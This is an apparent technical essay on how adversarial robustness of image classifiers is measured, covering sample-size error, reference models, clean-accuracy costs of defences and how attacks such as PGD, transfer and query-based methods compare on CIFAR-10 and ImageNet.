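At 10% disagreement, a sample of 1,000 contains about 100 images that only one model classifies correctly, and the first model would be right on about 63 of them. If the models were equally good, the first would be right on between 40 and 60 in about 95% of samples, so a result of 63 to 37 is good evidence that the first model is better. This comparison is called McNemar's test. At 20% disagreement, the expected result is 113 to 87, which is within the 95% range for equally good models. The expected result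 is good evidence only if the disagreement rate is below about 18%. Even at 10%, about one sample in four would by chance give a result too close to count as evidence.

A thousand shared images can probably put these two models in the right order. Whether they can establish the difference depends on how many images only one of the models gets right under attack, which papers seldom report. Researchers could solve this by publishing which images each model got right.

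CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are too few to establish smaller gaps. The fourth and fifth entries differ by 0.38 points, and if the two models disagree on 10% of images, establishing that gap would take about 27,000 images. The full test set shows which model scores higher on those 10,000 images, but not which would do better on new ones.

### Random draws and unusual images

Ozbulak and colleagues measured how much the choice of test images affects attack success rates. They drew 1,000 images at random from the 19,025 ImageNet images that all seven of their models classified correctly, and recorded how often adversarial examples computed on one model also fooled another. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of models they examined. For PGD examples computed on a large vision transformer, ViT-L, and tested on a smaller one, ViT-B, the success rate averaged 67.2% and ranged from 61.7%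 to 74.0% across samples.

Most of this range is ordinary sampling error. At a rate of 67.2%, the standard error for a sample of 1,000 from 19,025 images is 1.45 points, and the extremes of 10,000 draws typically lie about 3.85 standard errors from the average. Chance alone would give a range of roughly 61.6% to 72.8%. The observed minimum matches this almost exactly, and the maximum is somewhat higher. A single sample would rarely come near either extreme, since 95% of samples should fall between 64.4% and 70.0%.

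Some of their other ranges are too wide for this explanation to account for. For the Carlini–Wagner attack from ViT-L to AlexNet, an older network, they report a range of 6.1% to 18.2% with an average of 12.5%, but simple random sampling should give roughly 8.6% to 16.4%. The cause of the extra spread is unclear.

To study images that are unusually easy or hard to attack, Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the gap between the model's two highest class probabilities. They called the tenth with the smallest gaps fragile and the tenth with the largest gaps hard. PGD examples made on ViT-L succeeded against ViT-B for an average of 86.0% of the fragile images and 52.6% of the hard ones. Against AlexNet, the figures were 88.2% and 1.7%. A selection rule that favours confident or doubtful predictions can produce differences this large, which do not arise by chance in random samples of 1,000.

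Ordinary noise also reveals fragile images. Random noise or a uniform brightness shift, within the attacks' bound of 38/255, changed at least one model's answer for 9,615 of the 19,025 images. Adversarial examples made from these images transferred far more often than those made from the rest.

Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out images at both extremes to make results more stable. They report that this cut the largest difference between samples from 12.5 to 7.6 points. For ViT-L to ViT-B, however, leaving out the top and bottom quarters narrowed the range only from 12.3 to 10.1 points. There is little reason to expect a larger reduction, because the formula for the error of a success rate depends on the rate and the number of images, and the average rate barely changed. With images left out, the result also no longer describes the original dataset.

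### The 512-image check

Some defences are so slow that even 1,000 images are too many to test on. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed one such defence, DiffPure. It adds random noise to an image to drown out any adversarial perturbation, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. With the settings for the main ℓ∞ test, this took 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. An attack has to repeat the process many times, so Nie and colleagues measured robust accuracy on a fixed random set of 512 test images.

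To check that these images were typical, they ran AutoAttack on them against models that already had RobustBench scores for the full test set. They found that the two scores differed by less than 1.5 points for most models and that the models' relative performance stayed the same.

| Adversarially trained model, ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 | Full test set | 512 images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10, no extra data | 56.17% | 59.18% | +3.01 |
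| Wu and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 60.04% | 62.11% | +2.07 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, no extra data | 60.75% | 61.72% | +0.97 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), WideResNet-28-10, no extra data | 63.44% | 65.24% | +1.80 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020), WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 65.88% | 66.02% | +0.14 |

The full results support a weaker conclusion. Of the eleven ℓ∞ models, five differed by more than 1.5 points. The second and third models in the table swapped places, as did two more pairs of models with similar architectures under the ℓ2 bound. These shifts are all within the margin of error of about four points for 512 images.

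Ten of the eleven ℓ∞ models scored higher on the 512-image set than on the full one, as would be expected if those images happened to be slightly easy. Such a shared shift matters little when models are tested on the same images. A shared shift probably also explains why all twelve clean accuracies that *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* compared were lower on 200 images than on 10,000.

The check provides little evidence about DiffPure itself, because all the rescored models were adversarially trained classifiers. These tend to fail on the same images, and a defence that works differently may fail on others. The DiffPure paper reports a robust accuracy of 70.64 ± 0.39% with a WideResNet-28-10. The 0.39 cannot include the error from the choice of images, which alone has a standard error of 2.0 points and so gives a sampling margin of about four points.

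On the same 512 images, the best comparable model without extra data scored 65.24%, 5.4 points below DiffPure. Chance could plausibly explain that gap only if the two models disagreed on at least about 39% of the images. The main weakness of the result was the attack used on DiffPure rather than sampling error. The comparison could not show whether that attack was strong enough, and later attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy substantially.

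### Sample sizes in 2026

Small samples remain common. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images. Their models recognise faces rather than CIFAR-10 classes, but the same formula applies. The margin is largest, at 3.1 points, when robust accuracy is 50%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, or 2,500 images, citing limited computing resources. It tests a new final layer on four published models and reports gains in robust accuracy of 1.6, 2.2, 2.3 and 5.6 points. A single score near 70% has a margin of 1.8 points for new images. However, each modified model was tested on the same images as its original, so the rate at which the two versions disagree matters more than this margin when judging the gains. The gain of 1.6 points is larger than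 chance would explain if the two versions disagreed on fewer than about 17% of the images. Disagreement that low is likely, because the two versions share most of their parameters.

The paper also notes that its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, and attributes the difference to running attacks for 40 steps instead of 100. Sampling could explain the difference equally well, since scores on a quarter of the test set have a margin of error of 1.6 points relative to scores on the full set.

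*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses fixed sets of 1,000 images to evaluate combinations of attacks on 20 CIFAR-10 models. Sampling error matters more when the differences being measured are small, as they often are between strong attacks. On the released network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, the full AutoAttack breaks 71 more of the 10,000 test images than its first attack does alone. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about seven of these images, but the number could vary by chance from two to twelve. The sample would very probably show that the other three attacks break additional images, but its estimate of the increase could range from 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points.

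### Differences between classes

Random samples also vary in their mix of classes, and some CIFAR-10 classes are much easier to attack than others. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) cites work by Benz and colleagues in which a model's robust accuracy varied by more than 30 percentage points between classes. When Schwinn and colleagues attacked 17 models, airplanes, automobiles, horses, ships and trucks were often among the images that every model got right, while birds, cats, deer and dogs were mostly among those that every model got wrong. Successful attacks tended to make models confuse particular pairs, such as cat and dog, automobile and truck, or airplane and ship. Airplane and ship images often have similar backgrounds.

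*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes for a ResNet-18. Shah and colleagues found much the same with a different measure. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, they calculated a certified score for each class, based on the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the runner-up. The score is a lower bound on the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the model's prediction, not a robust accuracy. Cat had the lowest score in 13 models and automobile the highest in 10.

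Adversarial training does not seem to be the only cause of uneven robust accuracy across classes. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports the same unevenness in a network trained only on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Shah and colleagues likewise suspect that the differences come from the images themselves. They also found larger gaps between classes in models with higher overall scores. This may be partly because scores that are all close to zero cannot differ by much.

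A random sample of 1,000 test images contains 100 cats on average, but can easily have as few as 82 or as many as 118. If a sample has 20 cats too many and 20 automobiles too few, and the model's robust accuracy is 30 points lower on cats than on automobiles, the overall score falls by 0.6 points. Drawing exactly 100 images from each class removes this source of error. The full test set also has equal classes, so the plain average over such a sample needs no correction.

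The gain in precision is modest. Suppose that a model has a robust accuracy of 85% on five classes and 55% on the other five, which gives 70% overall. With equal numbers from each class, only the variance within classes remains:

(0.85 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.45)/2 = 0.1875, compared with 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for a simple random sample.

The margin for 1,000 images falls from 2.8 to 2.7 points, about the same improvement as testing 120 more images. Most of the error remains because images within a class also differ widely in difficulty.

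Equal sampling is more useful for comparing classes because it guarantees a minimum number of images in each. But with 100 images per class, the margin of error is almost 10 points for a class with 50% robust accuracy. The full test set has 1,000 images per class, which reduces the margin to 3.1 points. A 30-point gap between cats and automobiles would be clear with either, but a sample of 1,000 images in total would be too small to tell reliably whether cat or deer is the weaker class if they differ by only a few points.

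## The naturally trained model as a reference

A robust accuracy or an attack success rate means little without a reference. The simplest reference is a naturally trained model, also called a standard or vanilla model, which is trained only on unaltered images. Researchers test their attack code on such a model because they already know what the result should be. When they build a defence, they compare its clean accuracy with a natural model's to see how much clean accuracy the defence loses. Researchers also use natural models to rank attacks by strength, but these models are poorly suited to that purpose.

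### A check on attack code

The last entry on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list is a naturally trained WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy from 94.78% to 0.0% at 8/255. If a new white-box attack leaves this network with 20% accuracy, the attack is at fault. The same test on a robust model is less conclusive, because nobody knows that model's true robust accuracy.

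*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' inventors, on five CIFAR-10 networks, including this one. One library's version of APGD had a success rate of 5.2% on this network. The benchmark counts initial errors as successes, and 5.2% is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The attack had run the network forward once and never computed a gradient. When Cinà and colleagues supplied the images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, the same code did about as well as the best versions of APGD, so the bug probably lies in how it handles batches. Someone testing a new defence could easily have mistaken this failure for robustness.

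Earlier results for the same attack can also expose weak code. DEEPSEC was a 2019 platform that reimplemented many published attacks and defences to compare them. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, pointed out that its attacks' success rates were far too low. On MNIST, with a bound of 0.3, DEEPSEC's developers reported 30.4% for the single-step attack FGSM, but Carlini's version reached 66% on their model. They reported 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had found 100%. Chance doesn't explain the FGSM result, because DEEPSEC's code averaged 32.7% over 16 runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which puts 66% almost five standard deviations above the mean.

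Carlini and colleagues recommend a version of this check for every new defence. A defence usually adds several parts to a base model, some to provide robustness and others to repair side effects. The tester removes the first kind and attacks what is left. If the model still seems robust, one of the remaining parts is probably obstructing the attack. They also recommend trying any new attack on models already known to be insecure, since it is easy to design an attack that fails on every model.

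Passing the check is only weak evidence that an attack is good. In *AttackBench*, even FGSM succeeds against the naturally trained network on 99.8% of images when the perturbation can be any size.

### Ranking attacks on a natural model

It is tempting to conclude that attack A is stronger than attack B because it does better on a natural model. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. On the same images and within the same bound, A succeeds against the natural model more often than B.
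2. The difference comes from the two methods, and not from chance, settings or programming errors.
3. The two attacks would keep the same order on other models, including those built to resist attack.
4. Therefore A is the stronger attack.

On CIFAR-10, success rates against a naturally trained model usually can't rank attacks. The model is so easy to fool at 8/255 that any competent attack succeeds on every image, and two attacks that both reach 100% may still differ in strength. Even without a bound, the success rate shows little more than whether an implementation works. Cinà and colleagues ran 33 implementations of ℓ∞ attacks on the natural network with no limit on the perturbation. Of these, 23 reached exactly 100%, seven more reached at least 99.7%, and the other three stayed below 11%.

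Carlini and colleagues therefore advise authors to report the distance an unbounded attack needs, not how often it succeeds. *AttackBench* turns these distances into a score called optimality. For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful perturbation found by any of its attacks as the best known distance. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ the bound at which the best known perturbations have broken every image. Let S be the area under one attack's curve of robust accuracy against the bound, from 0 to ε₀, and S* the same area for the best known distances. Then

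optimality = (ρε₀ − S) / (ρε₀ − S*).

An attack that always finds the best known distance scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose that three correctly classified images have best known distances of 0.004, 0.008 and 0.020, so that ε₀ is 0.020. Attack A finds these distances, and attack B finds 0.006, 0.012 and 0.030. Both succeed on all three images at the usual bound of 0.031. Each image adds to an attack's score the amount by which the attack's distance falls short of ε₀. These amounts are 0.016, 0.012 and 0 for A, and 0.014, 0.008 and 0 for B, so B's optimality is 0.022/0.028, or 79%. B's distances are 50% larger than A's on every image, but the score also depends on the hardest image in the set, which determines ε₀.

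Every attack in the table succeeded against the natural network on 100% of images. Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes per image, where a pass is one run of the network, either forward to get its output or backward to get a gradient.

| Attack (source of the code) | Optimality | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted APGD (original) | 99.5% | 1,366 |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 96.9% | 1,990 |
| Trust Region (AdvLib) | 84.9% | 24 |
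| PGD (ART) | 77.4% | 1,990 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.0% | 95 |
| Carlini–Wagner (AdvLib) | 61.0% | 1,514 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ART) | 42.3% | 1,997 |

Attacks with indistinguishable success rates differ clearly in perturbation distance and number of passes. Trust Region finds fairly small perturbations with less than 2% of the computation that targeted APGD uses. This saving matters when an attack has to be run millions of times, for example during training, but much less in the final test of a defence because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

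The later steps of the argument remain doubtful even with the better measure. Five libraries' versions of PGD, run with default settings, range from 77.4% to 96.9% on this network, so a difference of several points between two attacks may come from the code or the settings rather than the method. The ranking of attacks also does not reliably carry over to other models. DeepFool beats AdvLib's Carlini–Wagner attack here, but on an adversarially trained network it scores 59.7% against Carlini–Wagner's 94.9%.

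The optimality scores also contain an error. The version of APGD that never computed a gradient should score 0% under the definition of optimality, but Cinà and colleagues list it at 66.0%, above both Carlini–Wagner versions. Optimality scores are useful only alongside success rates, which reveal such cases.

Using a natural model to select which attacked images count can also distort a ranking. DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples on a natural model and tested each defence only on the examples that fooled that model. A single-step attack fooled the natural model on 134 of 1,000 images, and 39% of those examples also fooled an adversarially trained model. The iterative version fooled the natural model on all 1,000 images, and 16.3% of those examples also fooled the adversarially trained model. As Carlini points out, the two percentages have different denominators. Out of the same 1,000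 images, the single-step attack fooled the defended model on about 52 and the iterative attack on 163, although the percentages make the single-step attack appear more than twice as good.

### The cost of a defence in clean accuracy

Most papers on defences report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have scored. Bunzel set out to supply the missing number in *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026. It covers 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists and defines the accuracy gap as

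Δ = clean accuracy of the robust model − accuracy of a natural reference.

A negative gap is a loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel argues that a company choosing a model needs this figure, because a clean accuracy of 84% could mean a loss of two points or ten.

Bunzel took the best score, the median, and the median of the top ten from the Papers with Code website, which ranks published classifiers by accuracy. Each has one version for all entries and one for entries marked as using no extra training data. Another reference is the best score published up to the year of the robust model. For the architecture-matched reference, Bunzel looked up the accuracy that the same type of network achieves with ordinary training. The table gives the mean gaps in percentage points, using all entries.

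| List | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to best of its time | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 |

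The gap in clean accuracy depends on the reference because a robust model and a record-holding natural model differ in more than adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, which is 12.2 points below the best natural score of 99.50% but 7.9 points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. The other 4.3 points separate two natural models, so adversarial training cannot have caused them. The full 12.2 points may matter to someone choosing between available models, but the 7.9-point gap is the better measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

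Using the median score instead of the best makes little difference on CIFAR-10, where the leading natural models are all close to 99%. It nearly halves the gap on ImageNet, where the entries range from 38.1% to 91.0%. Allowing for the date changes almost nothing, since the CIFAR-10 record has been 99.50% since 2020. The gap is smaller for the strongest defences, with the ten most robust ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 averaging 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the record.

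### How far the gaps can be trusted

The architecture-matched gap is the most informative of these figures but the least reliable. Of 184 matches, 94 are approximations, because Bunzel found no natural score for the exact architecture. On the main CIFAR-10 list, 55 of 96 are approximations. For the WideResNet-70-16, a popular choice for robust models, Bunzel uses the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. That is lower than the 96.0% used for the WideResNet-28-10, although one would expect the largest of the three to do at least as well as the others. The gap is therefore probably understated for the largest networks.

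When only exact matches count, the gap grows on both CIFAR-10 lists, from −7.59 to −7.92 points under the ℓ∞ bound and from −3.50 to −4.04 under the ℓ2 bound. Bunzel's summary describes the gap as narrower. That is true of CIFAR-100, where it shrinks from −17.47 to −13.96 points, but only ten models there have exact matches. Since the exact matches are a different set of models, these shifts don't measure the error of the approximations.

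Even when the robust and natural models share an architecture, the natural scores come from different training recipes. The 96.0% for the WideResNet-28-10 comes from the paper that introduced the architecture, whereas RobustBench's natural network of the same type has 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16% clean accuracy, which is 3.8 points below the first reference and 2.6 below the second. That model also trained on 20 million synthetic images, which neither natural network had. Extra images tend to help ordinary training too, so a natural network given the same images might score higher and widen the gap.

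The filter for extra data does not seem to work either. On all four lists, the best score is the same with and without it. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on huge collections of captioned and labelled images outside ImageNet, yet it is marked as using no extra data.

The largest gap, −54.77 points, belongs to the small certified network with 44.73% clean accuracy. Its designers built it so that a proof would be feasible, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how much clean accuracy adversarial training generally sacrifices. Without it, the mean gap to the best natural model is −11.57 instead of −12.01. It is evidently one of the two models without an architecture match, since the largest matched gap is −15.76. The two averages therefore cover slightly different sets of models. Four other models have a robust accuracy below 1.5%, so their clean accuracy reflects the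 loss from a defence that failed. Excluding these four as well gives a mean of −11.7.

None of this overturns the main finding that no robust model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is as accurate as its natural reference. The typical loss is still seven or eight points when exact matches replace approximate ones, though the second decimal place of such figures has no real meaning.

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

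*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 naturally trained ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. In the fitted curve, each halving of the error rate reduced the average size of the perturbation needed by the same amount. But these models differed in architecture and none had a defence, so the pattern doesn't show that making a given model robust must lower its accuracy.

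Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave a case in which robustness provably requires a loss of accuracy. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all d has a variance of only 1/d. With η = 3/√d, the sign of this average matches y more than 99% of the time.

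An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so their average points to the wrong label in over 99% of cases. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so the attacker needs a change of only 0.06. This barely changes the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

A classifier that relies only on the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. The strong feature is misleading in the other 5% of examples, and a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these. It must therefore usually follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. An attack makes the 95% of examples with a correct strong feature look exactly like examples with a misleading one. The 99% accurate classifier then gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all examples. In general, a clean accuracy of 1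 − δ limits robust accuracy to at most δp/(1 − p). More training data cannot raise this limit, because it follows from the distribution itself.

The proof of this result covers one artificial distribution, although Bunzel describes it as showing that the trade-off is inherent. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that CIFAR-10 does not resemble that distribution, because the artificial classes overlap, whereas CIFAR-10 images from different classes lie several times further apart than the usual bound. If all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest possible image is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size r, because such a change leaves an image at most r from its own class and at least r from every other.

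That proof also has a gap, because the classifier requires every possible image of each class and the 50,000 training images don't provide this. Yang and colleagues concede that their measurements cover only the existing images, not the whole distribution. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that a perfect classifier might exist while networks still got their accuracy from fragile features and lost some of it when training removed those features. The two papers are therefore compatible on what is possible in principle, but they disagree about whether better training can remove the loss of accuracy in practice.

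Yang and colleagues attribute the loss in clean accuracy to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, compared with 93.81% for a naturally trained network. They then tried dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it to one setting of TRADES raised clean accuracy from 85.55% to 86.43% and robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 46.63% to 49.01%. Clean and robust accuracy can therefore improve together, but most of the loss in clean accuracy remained. With plain adversarial training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

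Later models have narrowed the gap much further. RobustBench's top entry has a clean accuracy 1.1 points below the leaderboard's natural network, which is strong evidence that much of the early loss came from limited data and model size. Robust training may still reduce clean accuracy by more than this gap suggests, because the robust model is far larger than the natural one and also trained on 300 million synthetic images.

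Mixtures of a natural and a robust network come even closer. MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, and the earlier adaptive smoothing has 95.23% and 68.06%. (Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap to the CIFAR-10 record, −4.27 points, but that figure belongs to adaptive smoothing.) Both have higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's natural network. Their robust network appears to be the leaderboard's fifth entry, which has 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on its own. Compared with that entry, MixedNUTS gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 point of robust accuracy, which is a good trade-off. The natural network may well be more accurate alone than in the mixture.

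Directly measuring the accuracy still lost to adversarial training would require training the same large network twice on the same real and synthetic images, once with attacks and once without. Bunzel found no published score for a naturally trained WideResNet-70-16 or WideResNet-94-16, and proposes training both as a next step.

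## The adversarially trained model as a reference

Unlike a naturally trained network, an adversarially trained one withstands even strong attacks on some images. The number of these images depends on the attack, so the network can help researchers rank attacks. Researchers often test attacks on both naturally and adversarially trained networks. The best-known pair of CIFAR-10 networks comes from a public contest that Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in July 2017.

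### The 2017 challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a robust network with the method from their paper. They published the architecture and training code but kept the trained weights and the random seed secret. Contestants sent in altered copies of all 10,000 test images, with no colour value changed by more than 8 on the 0–255 scale. The group ran the secret network on each submission and returned its accuracy and its answer for every image. Anyone could download two other networks to develop attacks on: "natural", trained on unaltered images, and "adv_trained", trained to resist attack. The group also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret weights so contestants could later check that nobody had replaced them.

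Until the group released the secret weights on 10 December 2017, contestants had to compute perturbations on another network and hope they transferred. The contest then continued with white-box attacks. The table lists the entries up to August 2018. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares the network's score for the correct class with its highest score for a wrong one.

| Attack | Network used to compute it | Accuracy of the secret network |
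|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Carlini–Wagner loss | natural | 85.23% |
| FGSM, Carlini–Wagner loss | adv_trained | 67.25% |
| PGD, Carlini–Wagner loss | adv_trained | 64.38% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | adv_trained | 63.39% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy loss | secret network | 55.55% |
| FGSM, Carlini–Wagner loss | secret network | 54.92% |
| PGD, 20 steps, Carlini–Wagner loss | secret network | 47.76% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy loss | secret network | 47.04% |
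| The same with ten random restarts | secret network | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | secret network | 44.71% |

The group supplied all four transfer entries on the opening day. It had promised to add any attack that beat the existing ones to the leaderboard, so apparently no outsider got below 63.39% in five months. The best white-box entry was a new method from Tianhang Zheng. It was only half a point better than plain PGD with ten restarts, which Zheng entered three days later.

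### The source of a transfer attack

The weakest and strongest transfer entries are 21.84 points apart. They differ in the source network, the number of gradient steps and the loss. Changing only the source network, with FGSM and the same loss, makes a difference of 17.98 points. Switching from FGSM to PGD on the robust source then adds 2.87 points, and changing the loss adds 0.99.

RobustBench lists the secret network with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. FGSM examples generated on the natural network lowered the secret network's accuracy by only 1.9 points, while those generated on the robust network lowered it by 19.9. A researcher who had tried only the natural network as a source could have concluded that the secret network was almost immune to transfer attacks.

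Mądry and colleagues ran a fuller experiment with the attack method held fixed. They trained a narrow network and one ten times as wide, each in three ways: on unaltered images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. They then computed seven-step PGD perturbations on each network and tested them on separately trained networks. The table gives the results for two of the wide target networks.

| Source of the perturbations | Accuracy of the natural target | Accuracy of the PGD-trained target |
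|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Natural, narrow | 10.9% | 86.4% |
| Natural, wide | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| FGSM-trained, wide | 51.3% | 86.3% |
| PGD-trained, narrow | 79.1% | 72.1% |
| PGD-trained, wide | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| The target itself (white-box) | 4.1% | 50.0% |

Adversarial perturbations transfer best between networks trained in the same way. Those from the natural wide network make another natural network misclassify every image but lower the robust network's accuracy by 1.3 points. Perturbations from a robust network also transfer poorly to a natural one, though they still lower its accuracy by 15.5 points. Neither network is therefore a reliable source of perturbations for every target.

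Not every kind of adversarial training produces a good source model. The FGSM-trained network is no better than a natural one for attacking the robust target, and it is not robust itself, since white-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0.0%. Architecture also matters, as the narrow robust source does 7.9 points worse than the wide one. By publishing their architecture and training code, the group allowed contestants to build nearly the best possible source. An attacker who had to guess the architecture would probably do worse.

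In the table, the natural target surprisingly does worse against a transferred attack than against a white-box one. The transferred perturbations show that essentially every test image has an adversarial example within the bound, so the white-box attack must have missed some, evidently because seven steps of PGD can stall even on an undefended network.

The paper reports 78.7% accuracy against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss when the attack is transferred from a separately trained robust copy, but the corresponding challenge entry reduced accuracy to 64.38%. The reason for this 14-point difference is unclear, so the 78.7% figure is weak evidence that this loss transfers badly.

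Dong (2020) criticises DEEPSEC in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* for testing defences with adversarial examples computed on undefended models. Later work has matched the source model to the target more carefully. *Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (2020) combines transfer with queries to the target, and uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the source when the CIFAR-10 target is an adversarially trained wide network.

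### What queries add

The challenge's transfer attackers could not query the secret network while computing their perturbations. An attacker who can query the target and see its scores is much more dangerous. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) introduced SignHunter, an attack based on the observation that FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. SignHunter guesses all the signs, flips them all, and keeps the flip if the loss does not fall. It then does the same with each half of the signs, each quarter, and so on.

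With at most 5,000 queries per image, SignHunter lowered the secret network's accuracy to 47.16% on the full test set. That accuracy is 16 points below the result of the best transfer entry and almost the same as the result of 20-step white-box PGD. Successful attacks took 569 queries on average. Most of the network's apparent strength against black-box attacks came from the rule that attackers could not query it freely.

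SignHunter had an even larger effect on an ImageNet network trained on perturbations from other models to resist transfer attacks. A range of transfer attacks had produced an error rate of 33.4%, while SignHunter reached 40.61% after 20 queries and 90.75% after 1,000. A good score against transfer attacks therefore can't replace a test with queries or gradients.

### Do black-box attacks keep their order?

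Both natural and robust reference models are needed because attacks can rank differently on them. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) tests three black-box attacks on both kinds. NES and Bandits estimate the gradient from the network's responses to small random changes, and Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. The third attack, which the paper introduces, does not estimate gradients. It changes every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, because PGD perturbations mostly end up at these extremes. On CIFAR-10, it starts with 4×4-pixel blocks, switches the sign of a block when this raises the loss, and then divides the blocks into smaller ones.

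| | Robust CIFAR-10 network | Natural ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Images, all correctly classified | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| ℓ∞ bound | 8/255 | 0.05, or about 13/255 |
| Query limit | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| NES: success rate, mean queries | 29.5%, 2,872 | 80.3%, 1,660 |
| Bandits: success rate, mean queries | 38.6%, 1,877 | 94.9%, 1,030 |
| Parsimonious: success rate, mean queries | 48.0%, 1,261 | 98.5%, 722 |
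| White-box PGD, 20 steps: success rate | 47.2% | 99.9% |

The three black-box attacks rank in the same order on both networks. The best two differ by 9.4 points on the adversarially trained network and by 3.6 on the naturally trained one. Lowering the perturbation bound to 0.01 on the naturally trained network also widens the gap, to 8.9 points. A model that is easy to attack can therefore still be a useful reference if the bound is tight enough.

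White-box PGD and the parsimonious attack, which is black-box, change order between the two networks. On the natural network, at a bound of 0.01, the parsimonious attack is 18 points behind PGD. On the robust network it is 0.8 points ahead, or eight images out of 1,000. Such a small lead could easily be chance unless the two attacks disagreed on fewer than about 17 images. PGD also had only one start and 20 steps, so the comparison does not show that Moon and colleagues beat the best possible gradient attack. The results are better evidence that a black-box attack can roughly match ordinary PGD on the robust network.

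The two networks in this comparison also differ in dataset, architecture, bound and query limit. The attacks' stable order is encouraging, but the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence of the effect of adversarial training alone. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly used a better-matched pair, the challenge's natural and secret CIFAR-10 networks. On the natural one, SignHunter outperformed NES, Bandits and a third method under the ℓ∞ bound. On the secret one, they compared SignHunter only with transfer attacks and published white-box results, so their experiment doesn't test whether the order holds.

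Other comparisons show that it doesn't always. *Square Attack* reports results for Bandits, SignHunter and its own method on several networks. The next table gives the percentage of images on which each attack failed, out of correctly classified images for the ImageNet network and out of all images for the others. The last four networks use clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, two defences that constrain a network's output scores and that stronger attacks had already broken.

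| Network | ℓ∞ bound | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Logit pairing, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
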